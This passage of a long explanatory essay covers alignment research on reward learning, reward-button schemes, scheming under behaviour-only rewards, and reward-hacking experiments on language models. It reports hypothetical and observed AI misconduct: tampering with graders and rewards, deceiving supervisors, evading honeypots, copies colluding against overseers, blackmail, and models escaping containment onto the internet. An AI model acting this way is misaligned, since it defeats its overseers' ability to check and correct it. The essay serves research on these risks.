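The evidence from animals is mixed. In a machine that uses a single error for all its concepts, blocking follows mathematically if the two cues are separate concepts. If the new cue shares features with the old one, it starts with some of the old cue's value without any learning, which would look like a failure of blocking.

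The order of training therefore matters. A cleaning robot that has learned to expect reward from the green lamp will learn nothing about the tidy room it sees at the same moment. A designer could try two remedies based on Kamin's experiments with rats. The first is to show the robot the lamp without reward until it stops expecting any, just as Kamin could prevent the block by presenting the noise without shocks until the rats' fear had gone. The second is to raise the reward from 1 to 4, but the lamp and the room would then share the new error of 3 equally, and the lamp would end up with 2.5, against 1.5 for the room.

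A strong cue can also get most of the credit when neither cue was trained first. When Kamin paired his light with a much quieter noise from the beginning, the rats came to fear the light (0.03) but hardly the noise (0.42). This makes it harder to train a desire for something subtle. If a supervisor's broad smile and the quality of an argument are both active when the reward arrives, most of the credit may go to the smile.

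### One good meal, and the drug nobody tried

Once a concept has value, a planner can pursue it through steps that have never earned a reward. After one delicious restaurant meal, Byrnes can plan a return visit, including booking a table and finding out which bus to take during road construction. AlphaZero needed its reward millions of times to get very good at Go. Byrnes considers this a limitation of AlphaZero, not of reinforcement learning in general, and points out that people did not need millions of attempts to reach the Moon. If he is right, a few rewards could give a brain-like AGI a strong desire, and it could acquire the wrong desire just as quickly.

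Value also spreads from ends to means. When Byrnes first had a smartphone, he took it out because he wanted to check Twitter. Later he reached for it without knowing why, because the reaching itself had gained value. He thinks the brain doesn't label whether something is liked as a means or as an end. He would like an AGI to keep such a label, with a link from each liked concept back to the drive behind it, so that engineers could follow the links. He doesn't know whether this could work.

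Hearing about a reward has much less effect than getting it. Byrnes has never taken cocaine, and although he is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, he is mostly indifferent to the thought of taking it. His value function has not learned what the drug feels like from neuroscience papers. People become addicted by using cocaine, not by reading about it. A person can know that their value function underestimates a reward and still act on the underestimate.

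Knowing about addiction can lead people to refuse a drug they have never tried, but only by connecting the drug to things they already value, such as their health or job. Likewise, telling an AGI that a reward exists would not be enough to make it want that reward. The designer has to deliver the reward a few times, and do so before the system has reasons to avoid it or block the signal.

### Experiments in which the wrong concept gained value

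In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published the best-known demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, and rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end, jumping over obstacles as skilfully as before. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made this much rarer. In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. The training levels had more chests than keys. In levels with more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need.

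Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind reported similar failures the same year. In one experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert that knew the order. It learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner and was penalised repeatedly. Another agent trained in 25-step episodes, where it collected apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone.

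In each case the reward code was correct, and a second concept predicted the reward as well as the intended one did. The agents did not keep learning during the tests, as a brain-like system would. Running past the coin a few times would lower the value such a system had given to the end of the level, but that would not help with a mistake it could make only once.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a world with three states to prove how badly an agent can do when means are confused with ends in the reward itself. The agent waits in a common state, which it can leave only rarely. It then passes through an intermediate state, which has a reward of −1, to a goal with a large reward, and returns to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state for as long as it likes.

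Suppose the goal gives a reward of 20 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average, so that a full cycle takes 102. An agent that keeps cycling averages (20 − 1) / 102, or about 0.19 per step. If the designer adds a small bonus to the intermediate state because it leads to the goal, raising its reward from −1 to 1, cycling averages 21 / 102, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state gives 1 per step. The best policy under the new reward is to stay there and never reach the goal, which gives −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible result.

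Designers often add such bonuses to speed up learning. The same confusion can arise when a program learns the reward from people's choices. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream for her health, a program may infer that she enjoys vegetables. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps according to where those steps will lead, a standard method of learning rewards recovers the value function and treats it as the reward. In their three-state world, this always produces the worst policy. They prove the result only for that world, and they expect their definition of the confusion to be too strict for real settings.

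By the test given earlier, this is specification gaming, because the altered code gives the bad outcome a high reward. Whether the reward itself is wrong matters in a brain-like system, because its value function has to assign value to means for the system to plan. Suppose the reward is correct and the system has come to value the intermediate state at V. Each step it stays there produces an error of −1 + 0.9V − V, which is negative for any positive V, so the value falls and the system moves on. With the bonus in the code, the error stays positive until V reaches 10, and the system has no reason to leave.

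### Does the system come to want reward itself?

All rewarded events produce reward, so if a system has a concept of its own reward signal, that concept could gain more value than anything else. The system would then want to wirehead.

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents do not, in general, pursue reward. Someone who eats pizza with friends is thinking about the friends, the shop and the slice in front of them, so the reward strengthens those thoughts. It strengthens the thought "this will activate my reward circuitry" only if the person was having it. Similarly, a robot that gets a reward for putting trash in a can will come to care about trash. When it finds out that a button controls the reward, it will avoid pressing it, because doing so would make it care about something else. Textbook proofs that reinforcement learners end up maximizing reward assume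 that the learners try everything, and Turner points out that a person who learned this way would have to cross the world to try cocaine.

Turner was writing mainly about model-free methods, which adjust behaviour directly and don't plan with a world-model. Byrnes, who has planners in mind, thinks that he and Turner are both right. Turner denies that every AGI will want its reward button pressed, while Byrnes claims that a designer can deliberately make one that does. To meet the conditions above, the designer teaches the system about the world first, switches off competing drives, lets it see each press just before the reward, and presses the button a few times. If the designer hides the button, the system credits the reward to whatever it was doing, so sending a good email, for example, feels satisfying in the way that eating does.

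Byrnes adds that wanting the button pressed is different from wanting reward, just as wanting food when hungry is. To want reward itself, a person needs a concept of it, perhaps as "feeling good", and that concept has to gain value. He thinks this happens to almost everyone, but that the resulting desire is weak and is one of many. Blocking may be one reason it is weak, since the taste of food comes first and already predicts much of the reward.

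Commenters on *When is reward ever the optimization target* made a stronger case for reward-seeking. One described a choice between two levers, only one of which gives reward. A simple network learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the researcher switches the reward to the other lever. A network with a memory of its past rewards, trained by the same method, pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, without further training. The training method does no planning, but the network it produces tracks where the reward is. A second commenter expects very capable planners to pursue reward more consistently than people do. The standard objection is that most people say they would refuse to enter a machine that simulated a perfect life. The commenter answers that they refuse because their families' grief is so vivid to them, and that a more careful reasoner might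 accept.

*Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model from 2026, suggests that varied training favours reward-seeking, because the habit of working out what the grader rewards can help on any task, while skill at mazes helps only in mazes. In the simulations, training on more kinds of task allowed reward-seeking to win out even when it was rare at the start. But the model assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills, and nobody has yet tested it on a real training run. *Physics of RL* does report that explicit reasoning about reward has already emerged in language model training. Turner has revised his position on this point, writing in 2025 that he had not realized how imitating text could put thoughts about reward into a model before reinforcement began, and that reinforcement may well strengthen them.

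A system can be dangerous even if it doesn't want the reward itself. One reader of *Physics of RL* imagined a health assistant whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The assistant would seize the reward signal and defend it if it came to want the reward itself. If it wanted the measurements instead, it might force the user to exercise forever and stop anyone from switching it off.

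A brain-like AGI would start without any concept of reward, so its designer has more control over when the concept forms than a language-model developer does. One of Byrnes's readers suggested leaving the reward signal out of the world-model's inputs, but called this unstable because it would last only until the system looked at its own variables while running.

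## Rewards handed out by a human supervisor

Reward code can't detect whether a business plan is good or a report is honest, but it can detect a button press. So a designer could have a person judge the system's work and press a button when it is good. Byrnes examines this plan in *Reward button alignment*. He calls it terrible and would discard it, but he expects some people to be tempted by it and wants to know how far it could go before it fails.

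### Teaching the system to want the press

Byrnes compares the button to an addictive drug. The supervisor gives the system a few doses and can then offer more in exchange for work. As already described, the system first learns about the world, then the designer switches off its other drives, and the system watches a few presses, each followed by a reward. Byrnes also suggests resetting the value function to zero before the first press, so that no older desires compete with the button. The supervisor then promises to press the button if certain conditions are met, and keeps these promises so that the system comes to trust them.

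Byrnes thinks it is much harder to make a system want something abstract, such as to be helpful, than something as easy to see as a button press. A reward button also saves a lot of training, because an AGI could understand an offer of a press in return for doing a task. A dog can't understand an offer, so a trainer who wants it to walk on its hind legs has to reward it for small steps in that direction.

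### A billion dollars for one press

In an example from Byrnes, the supervisor puts $100,000 into a bank account and tells the system to make money with it. If the supervisor can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account, the supervisor will press the reward button a year after the withdrawal. During that year the supervisor checks for lawbreaking and any other "funny business". The supervisor alone decides what counts as funny business, so the system should ask beforehand if it is unsure.

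This system does not care about money, the law or the supervisor's welfare. It still has a reason to run an honest business, because the supervisor might not press the reward button if a crime came to light. The supervisor needs to hire competent lawyers and accountants but doesn't need to understand how the business works. Waiting a year before pressing the button gives the police and the public time to notice what the lawyers and accountants missed. Byrnes thinks offers like this could automate the economy and make trillions of dollars, until the system takes over.

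The supervisor's offer to press the reward button in exchange for work works only while honest work is the system's easiest way to get the button pressed. Byrnes therefore assumes that the system can't brainwash the supervisor, steal the button, kidnap the supervisor's children or send out copies of itself to gather power. He concedes that this is rather implausible for a system that can earn a billion dollars on its own, and suggests a smaller job instead, such as making a successful app.

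The system also has to be patient, because the supervisor needs time to check its work before pressing the reward button. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 per day, a press a year from now is worth 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 3%, of a press today, so the system would have little reason to work for it. At 0.9999 per day it is worth about 96%, but a system that patient would also be willing to spend a year preparing to take the button. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research makes a related point about language models in *Fitness-Seekers*. A model that cares only about its reward for the current task gains nothing from a takeover that would take longer than the task, but if it regards its whole period of use as one long task, a takeover could increase its reward.

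### Reward tokens

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a way to reward an AI that cares mostly about the near future. The designers generate a set of secret numbers before they create the AI, and they build it to value receiving these numbers. Staff hand out the numbers one at a time, at a steady rate, while the AI cooperates, and keep the rest where they can quickly destroy them if it tries to seize them. The AI can't forge these reward tokens because it can't guess the numbers.

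Bostrom also caps the total value the AI can ever get. Call that cap 1. The first token is worth 0.99, the second is worth 99% of what remains, which is 0.0099, and so on. Suppose the AI believes it has a 1% risk of losing the next token if it cooperates and a 2% risk if it rebels. Cooperation is worth at least the first figure below, even if no later token ever arrives. Rebellion is worth at most the second, even if success brings everything the AI could want.

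cooperate: 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801

rebel: 0.98 × 1 = 0.98

The difference is tiny because the calculation for cooperation counts only one token. Adding the second token, at the same 1% risk, raises the value of cooperating to about 0.9898.

The figure for rebellion assumes that an AI loses everything if it loses the next token. If it could get the same value from a later token, a failed rebellion would only delay its reward. The AI also estimates both risks itself, so the scheme depends on what it believes about its supervisors. Bostrom points out that they might change their minds, demand more, fail to notice good work or become incapacitated. If the AI puts the chance that any of these happens at 3%, cooperation is worth at most 0.97 and the AI rebels. The supervisors must also be able to tell whether the AI's work is really in their interest, which Bostrom warns is a large assumption.

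Finally, the AI has to want only the tokens. After three tokens, all later tokens together are worth one millionth of the total. Cooperation is still the better way to get them, but any other desire that matters more than a millionth, such as a little curiosity, would now determine what the AI does.

Byrnes objects that nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen goal with chosen numbers attached. He thinks a designer could still replace the button with tokens, using reward code that checks each number and giving the system a few early tokens to make it want more. But the system would have to learn what tokens are worth, and its value function could be very inaccurate for a plan as unfamiliar as rebellion. Byrnes also mentions giving keys to several people and requiring a certain number of them to agree before the system gets its token. He considers all this only slightly better than a button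 on a wall.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) describes a more recent scheme for language models that starts from what the model already wants. Developers would offer the model a real choice between a guaranteed payment and a 99% chance of the cheap thing it wants most, such as a perfect score. They would adjust the payment until the model was indifferent between the two, then pay that amount on every task unless they caught the model undermining their control. A model with only cheap desires should then attempt a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is higher than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will pay. If it is 90% confident, that threshold is about 0.89.

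When Redwood Research tried a small version of this on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. The scheme also has the same weakness as the tokens. Once the model has nearly all the reward it wants, its other desires, which might include helping, gaining power or stopping early, have more influence. The scheme suits a model whose desires start afresh with each task. If a system instead wants the button pressed for as long as possible, no supervisor can easily guarantee that.

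### Hiding the feedback

The supervisor could instead keep the button out of sight. In Byrnes's email example, the supervisor sometimes pauses the system just after it presses "send", reads and scores the email, then restarts the system with the reward already arriving. The system therefore never sees the supervisor press a button or look disapproving.

A system trained like this has no learned desire for the button and so no immediate reason to steal it. One reader argued, following Turner, that it would leave the button alone even after finding it, to protect the values it already had. Byrnes agrees that a capable AGI would want to protect its values, but he doubts they would be the right ones, since a person scoring emails can reward only what looks good to them. He expects the system to try to copy itself onto the internet, where it could gain power.

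Hiding the button also makes it useless as an incentive. The supervisor can't promise a press in return for a new kind of work if the system doesn't know or care about presses, so they have to reward each kind of work separately during training.

### Taking the button

A system that wants the button pressed would be willing to use theft, threats or deception to get it pressed. Byrnes suggests that if it gained power, it might force people to press the button over and over, drug or brainwash them into wanting to, or build a robot to do it. It might also make more buttons and connect them all to itself. It would probably want to wipe out most or all people, because they could interfere with the buttons, though it might prefer to "domesticate" humanity into a species of enthusiastic button pressers. He can't say which, because the system would be choosing among plans unlike any it had tried,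 so its value function's estimates would be guesses.

One reader noted that addicts often wish they could stop wanting the drug, so the system might try to remove its own desire for the button. Byrnes replied that addicts wish this because the drug interferes with their other drives, and the designer has switched off such drives in the system. He compares the result to clinical depression, in which music, friends and curiosity all lose their appeal. Another reader pointed out that addiction tends to make people less capable, which limits the harm they do, whereas a system that learns from its rewards may become more capable as it pursues them.

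Rewards from a human supervisor work only as long as the supervisor can keep the system away from the reward button, the people who press it and the system's own code. Byrnes says that reading the system's thoughts would not help much, because finding a plan to escape would only confirm what everyone expected.

Developers have recently failed to contain much less capable systems. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how models at OpenAI exploited an internal software system for over two months, using it to pass messages to one another and later gaining administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July 2026. The company removed the models' access and fixed the flaws, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon after, they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that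 hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been assigned.

### Wanting the press and wanting the signal

The system can want the button pressed without wanting reward itself. Byrnes thinks it probably wouldn't want reward itself while the security held, though he can't rule it out.

A single success at tampering could change that. Suppose the press has a weight of 1, and the system, while trying to build its own button, finds a way to write a reward of 100 directly into its signal. If it expected no reward, the prediction error is 100. With a learning rate of 0.1, and ignoring later rewards, the idea of writing to the signal gains a weight of 10, ten times that of the press.

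*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes something similar in rats that could step on a pedal to send a brief electric current through wires in their brains. When the wires were in the most effective places, a rat began to search eagerly after its first stimulation and learned to press the pedal within a minute or two. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then carried on at the same rate. To reach the pedal, well-fed rats crossed a grid that gave them far more painful foot shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would accept for a meal.

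To test whether the rats were pressing the pedal only out of compulsion, Olds made them run a maze to reach it. Their first run each day, before they had felt any current that day, took over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 on the following days, so they were running towards something they remembered. But they had not set out to control their own reward signals. The experimenters had put the pedal in front of them, and a rat presumably wants the pedal rather than anything it understands as reward. The craving also depended on where the wire was. One rat with a wire further forward in the brain pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had access to the pedal for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours.

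### Language models and their scores

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that a system that can tamper with its own reward does best by always tampering, under certain conditions. Suppose the highest possible reward is 1, tampering always gives 1, and honest work gives at most *r*, which is less than 1. The system then gives up at least 1 − *r* in reward at each step of honest work, so tampering is the best policy however the system values the future. The proof assumes that the system can tamper at any time and forever. Good security, or a supervisor who would switch the system off, could prevent this, so the proof applies to a reward button only once the system can defeat both.

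The experiment was also run on two small language models. In one version, the model did a task and then graded itself, and its grade was the reward. On one-sentence news summaries, Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to about 0.95, while the quality of its summaries, measured by overlap with reference summaries, stayed at about 0.05. Quality was about 0.20 when the reward was an outside score. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since self-grades on summaries were about 0.55 too high even when they didn't affect the reward. The other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right. Training strengthened the outputs that earned reward, which doesn't require the model to plan, so the experiment shows only that reinforcement will lead to tampering when the design allows it.

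Larger models tamper more deliberately. In 2024, Anthropic reported that a model had altered its own reward to always be a perfect 100 and had not told the user. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in the scoring code, even though they showed that they knew users didn't want this. Rogero reproduces results from one of METR's experiments, in which models cheated in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference, and asking them to use only the methods the designer probably intended raised the figure to 95%. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks that offered shortcuts, including tampering with the functions that evaluated the work. In 72% of the episodes where a model cheated, it wrote out a rationale for doing so. Studies conflict on whether more capable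 models cheat more often.

Scores in such tests usually aren't fed back to the model as reward, so a model that tampers with them is pursuing something that accompanied reward in training, as the button system would. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The researchers made two copies of each snapshot. They gave one copy invented documents stating that the automatic grader rewarded a certain coding style while the users or OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite. They gave the other copy documents stating the reverse. The gap between the two copies' coding styles showed how strongly the model favored the grader's preference over that of the users or leaders, and it tended to grow during training.

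Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. Whether the snapshot from late in training told the truth depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The study doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it to get something else, so the results don't show that these models want reward as such. Either kind of model is still a concern for a supervisor who gives rewards by pressing a button, because a system that follows the grader will be honest only as long as it expects honesty to be rewarded.

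### Buying a better plan

Byrnes finds the button less obviously terrible as a temporary measure. The supervisor would ask the system for a better plan for aligning AGI and press the button when it produced a good one. The security would then have to last only until the plan was ready.

The system could earn its button press with an alignment plan that sounds right but doesn't work. The supervisor could easily check the billion dollars by counting the money and waiting a year for scandals. A bad alignment plan might cause no trouble until someone used it on a much more capable system, long after the press. Experts already disagree strongly about which plans are any good, and Byrnes doesn't think outsiders can easily tell who is right.

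He considers using two copies of the system, where one proposes a plan, the other attacks it, and the supervisor presses the reward button for whichever is more convincing. He finds this idea more interesting here than he usually does. But both copies want control of the buttons, so they have a strong reason to cooperate against the supervisor. He thinks they would find it easier to persuade someone to connect them to the internet than to solve the alignment problem and explain the solution. He has no measurements to support this, and it might not hold for a system that was good at research and poor at deception.

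One reader thought that training AIs to seek reward might still help at an intermediate stage, because such AIs would be less likely to scheme for distant goals. The reader had in mind AIs that care only about the current training episode and so would have little reason to seize the reward process, but Byrnes's system plans much further ahead.

Redwood Research also wants safety research from imperfect AIs, and suggests giving them almost full reward regardless of the quality of their work. An AI that no longer needed to impress a grader could concentrate on being right. This depends on the AI also having some desire to help, but Byrnes's procedure removes every desire except the one for button presses. An AI trained that way would have no reason to do the research if it got the presses regardless.

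### Is the arrangement cruel?

Byrnes's first reaction is that the reward button is probably a mean way to treat an AGI, much as it would be cruel to get a person addicted to a drug and then supply it only in return for obedience. He expects a brain-like AGI to have a fairly clear claim to consciousness and moral consideration. On reflection he still dislikes the plan but is less sure, because a designer might be able to make the system want button presses without making it anxious when it doesn't get them.

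The presses themselves might not compensate a brain-like system at all, because wanting and liking seem to be separate processes in the brain. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a 2018 review, describes the evidence. L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine levels in the brain, doesn't make ordinary people report more pleasure. The size of the dopamine surge from L-DOPA or amphetamine is a much better predictor of how much people want more of the drug than of how much they like it. According to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, addicts come to want a drug more and more without enjoying it more. A brain-like system might similarly work very hard for a press that gave it little or no pleasure.

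Byrnes takes some comfort that the arrangement can't last, because any tragedy for the AGI would at least be short. He also thinks it carries very little risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. One reader found this ironic, because they had just read that the system might force people to press buttons over and over, and they imagined it doing this to 10⁴⁰ people.

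## Why rewarding visible behaviour can teach concealment

A supervisor with a reward button can respond only to what they notice, and almost every other reward function in use has the same limit. Byrnes's *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) deals with rewards that depend only on a system's visible actions and the state of the world. These behaviour-only rewards include the score in a video game and the usual reward for chatbots, where a second model trained on examples of good and bad answers rates each new answer.

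Byrnes argues that a brain-like AGI trained on rewards for visible behaviour will eventually scheme, meaning it will pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control or do something terrible. A lie is penalised only when someone detects it, so in practice the penalty is for getting caught.

### How a missed fake changes what the system wants

Suppose a supervisor inspects a system's work and gives a reward of 1 whenever a task looks finished. The system has two relevant concepts, "task done" and "seen as done". Each starts with a weight of 0 and has an activity of 1 when it applies. The learning rate is 0.2, and we ignore later rewards.

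At first, looking finished and being finished always occur together, so they share each error equally and the system learns to value each at 0.5. The lamp and the button press would also have settled at 0.5 if they had appeared together from the start.

Then the system leaves a task undone and the supervisor doesn't notice. Only "seen as done" is active:

error = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

seen as done = 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6

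Later the system finishes a task properly, but the supervisor wrongly thinks it failed. Only "task done" is active:

error = 0 − 0.5 = −0.5

task done = 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4

On the next ordinary task, the system predicts a reward of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 and gets 1, so there is no error to undo the change. More cases where "seen as done" and "task done" differ push their weights further apart until "seen as done" reaches 1 and "task done" reaches 0, the only pair of weights that predicts every reward correctly.

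Better inspection slows this down but doesn't change where it ends. Suppose the supervisor always recognises honest work and only rarely misses a fake. After each missed fake, the ordinary tasks that follow bring the total back to 1, but "task done" ends up losing a tenth of its weight. After 22 missed fakes its weight is below 0.05, whether the system did a hundred or a million honest tasks between fakes. Catching the other fakes doesn't reverse this, because "seen as done" is not active when the supervisor sees through a fake, so the penalty falls on something else, such as "caught".

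### From faking to scheming

To explain how a system that only wants to look finished might come to plan an escape, Byrnes asks what would help a system achieve almost any goal. His example is a system in a lab that secretly sends a copy of itself onto the internet, where the copy gathers money and power by any means available. The original then has what he calls a "friend on the outside". The friend can hire ghostwriters and run extra experiments if the original wants to write a great scientific paper, or blackmail the staff if it wants reward itself.

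Byrnes admits that this argument isn't airtight, because reinforcement learning often fails to find strategies that would earn more reward. A commenter also argued that each reward covers a limited period, so a system should want power only if power increases its reward within that period. Byrnes answered that people don't plan this way. His ten-year-old has a 30-year career plan, which is longer than the child has been alive.

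### Objections and replies

An obvious objection to Byrnes's argument is that designers could catch the system misbehaving and punish it until it disliked misbehaving. They could even set up honeypots, which are fake opportunities to break the rules unseen. Byrnes replies that a prisoner who has been harshly punished for each of a few escape attempts still wants to leave, and will do so if a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open.

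Byrnes explains the mistake with an example about scones. Someone who likes good scones and buys a bad one learns that this scone was bad, but still likes good ones. Likewise, a system caught by a honeypot learns that this opportunity was a trap. It gets better at spotting traps but still likes breaking rules when nobody finds out. The comparison with the prisoner is slightly unfair, because he wanted his freedom before anyone punished him, whereas the system comes to like undetected rule-breaking only if some of it has been rewarded. Byrnes thinks some always will be, because no supervisor catches everything. He still recommends honeypots as a check on the system, though he expects very powerful AIs to recognise them.

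Another objection is that learning algorithms tend to favour simple solutions, and "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will find out". Byrnes replies that game-playing programs already learn such exceptions, for example that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad unless the ghost is blue. A preference for simplicity can decide between the two rules only when the system has no evidence, and each time it successfully fakes compliance, it gets evidence for the rule with the exception.

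Byrnes expects the system to fool automated graders as well as people, even if the graders have learned from a huge number of labelled examples, because they give strange ratings to inputs unlike those examples. Penalising everything unfamiliar would also penalise new ideas. A commenter suggested a more careful version, in which the grader estimates its own uncertainty and subtracts, say, five standard deviations from its rating. The system could then earn the full reward for a new idea by first finding a safe way to test it. This would help with outcomes for which the grader's estimated uncertainty is high, but it would do little against a convincing fake, which the grader would rate highly with little uncertainty.

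Byrnes had more trouble with the suggestion that AI assistants could serve as inspectors, so that supervision improves along with the system. He first argued that the assistants would be imperfect and might scheme too. A critic in the comments replied that they only have to be good enough that the system can't exploit them systematically. People could start from a trustworthy human overseer, the critic said, and use each generation of AI to help check the next. The critic also accused Byrnes of assuming that the hostile AI has perfect abilities while the helpful ones have all the weaknesses. Byrnes rewrote that part of his essay twice and conceded that assistants might stop a system of similar ability from sliding very far.

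The example above supports the critic up to a point, because it works only if the system can tell which fakes will succeed. If one fake in a hundred succeeds and the system can't tell which, it will value faking a task at about 0.01, far below honest work. So supervisors have to be unpredictable as well as alert.

Byrnes kept the narrower claim that the system would like to escape if it were sure of getting away with it. He compares the system to a child who enjoys being high up on a climbing frame and says he wants to go to outer space. Adults can easily keep the child out of a rocket, but to prevent the wish they would have to keep him off every hill and tree. Similarly, to prevent the wish to escape, a supervisor would have to make sure that no small breach of the rules was ever rewarded.

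A system might also form honest habits early and then refuse to try deception, as a non-smoker refuses a first cigarette. Byrnes thinks this is harder with honesty, because there is no clear first act of deception to refuse. A system that earns reward for saying what it believes will eventually say something it is only 95% sure of, then 90%, and get the same reward. He describes a similarly gradual shift from flattery to manipulation, and from leaving out a borderline detail to covering one's tracks. He gave this point less weight after criticism, and it is weaker than the others, since a system with a strong enough dislike of deception could notice the shift.

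He is not reassured by companies' good commercial reasons to stop their models from lying, because trial and error removes only the lies that designers can see. He also doubts that a system kept too ignorant to scheme could be of any help against other people's AIs. He rejects rewarding each step based on a supervisor's approval given in advance, mainly because he thinks it would limit the system's abilities too much.

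### The same argument against other rewards

Byrnes hopes for rewards that depend partly on the system's own thoughts. A reader objected that his argument applies to any imperfect reward, including those. If the reward code checks for an internal sign of sincerity, the system can learn to produce that sign without being sincere, and the rule becomes "be sincere unless you can fool the detector". In the example, "seen as sincere" would replace "seen as done", and the arithmetic would be the same.

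Byrnes partly agreed. He said the pessimistic argument also applies to at least some rewards that aren't behaviour-only, such as a curiosity reward, and that he hoped to write about whether and how it fails for others. So the argument shows a weakness of behaviour-only rewards but doesn't show that reading the system's thoughts would remove it.

### Does cheating spread to other misconduct?

Nobody can test the argument on a brain-like AGI, but researchers have tested a related worry on language models: that rewarding a model for cheating on one kind of task might lead it to behave badly elsewhere. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained on examples of insecure code went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, which they called emergent misalignment. Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning.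 Their models learned to cheat on coding tasks and then sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims.

Attempts to reproduce this have given mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained four openly available models on programming contests with three built-in ways to cheat, such as stopping the program before the tests ran. The models learned to cheat in most versions of the experiment, but other misconduct was inconsistent. In the tabulated runs, average rates of misconduct across four tests were between about 2% and 15%. Much of this came from one test, in which the model can gain a bigger role at a trading firm by framing a colleague for breaking the law. In the worst run, the model framed the colleague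 71% of the time.

Two of their side results bear on concealment. When they added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's outputs, one model kept cheating, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. In another check, telling a misbehaving model that it was being evaluated reduced its misconduct more than telling it to act ethically. Both findings rest on very few runs, and the team puts little weight on them.

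In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no spread from cheating to wider misconduct. They trained two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks without telling them how to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote a phrase like "let's cheat" before cheating. On one set of tasks, which the researchers had designed so that no single trick would always work, it replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. The cheating carried over to some unfamiliar tasks, including a chess test, but scores on six tests of wider misconduct stayed at about zero. The researchers then tried to cause wider misconduct by telling GPT-OSS during training that cheating was terrible and evil. It briefly stopped cheating, then started again, and behaved no worse on the misconduct tests.

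The researchers' best guess is that the models learned a set of exploits but only a weak drive to use them. In new environments, a model would often try one exploit and then give up. The researchers also warn that almost all their tasks involved software and that the training may have been too short or badly tuned.

### Mitigations that worked, and what they left behind

Jose and Stastny (2026) report the clearest test of remedies so far in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. By the end, the models that had learned to cheat did so about 100% of the time, and their scores for wider misconduct had risen as they cheated more. The misconduct score averages ten measures, one of which is whether the model resorts to blackmail to stop its owners from installing a monitor.

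Fixing the flaws in the tests prevented the rise. So did inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The inoculated models still cheated, but on the wider tests they scored much like models that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model this reassurance beforehand, through about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model seemed convinced, and kept its new opinion even when a challenger debated it. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. It scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents, where higher is worse. When the researchers instead used documents to link cheating with a particular style of moral reasoning, a link the model didn't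 already have, that link carried through the later training. They suspect that the first documents could not override an association between cheating and bad character that the model had absorbed from ordinary text. Someone testing a reward design could not have predicted the worse behaviour from the model's stated opinions.

Golechha and colleagues could not confirm that inoculation prompting helps. In their runs, models with such prompts showed the most misconduct on two tests, but the researchers later agreed with a reader that low rates and wide error bars made this hard to interpret.

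Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that a remedy for bad behaviour can hide it. They trained models on bad examples, applied various remedies, and asked questions such as how to make money quickly. Then they asked again with a detail resembling the bad examples, such as a mention of the sea for a model trained on poisonous fish recipes.

| Training | Bad answers to ordinary questions | Bad answers with a cue from training |
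|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | 0% | 8.7% on the worst of three questions shown |
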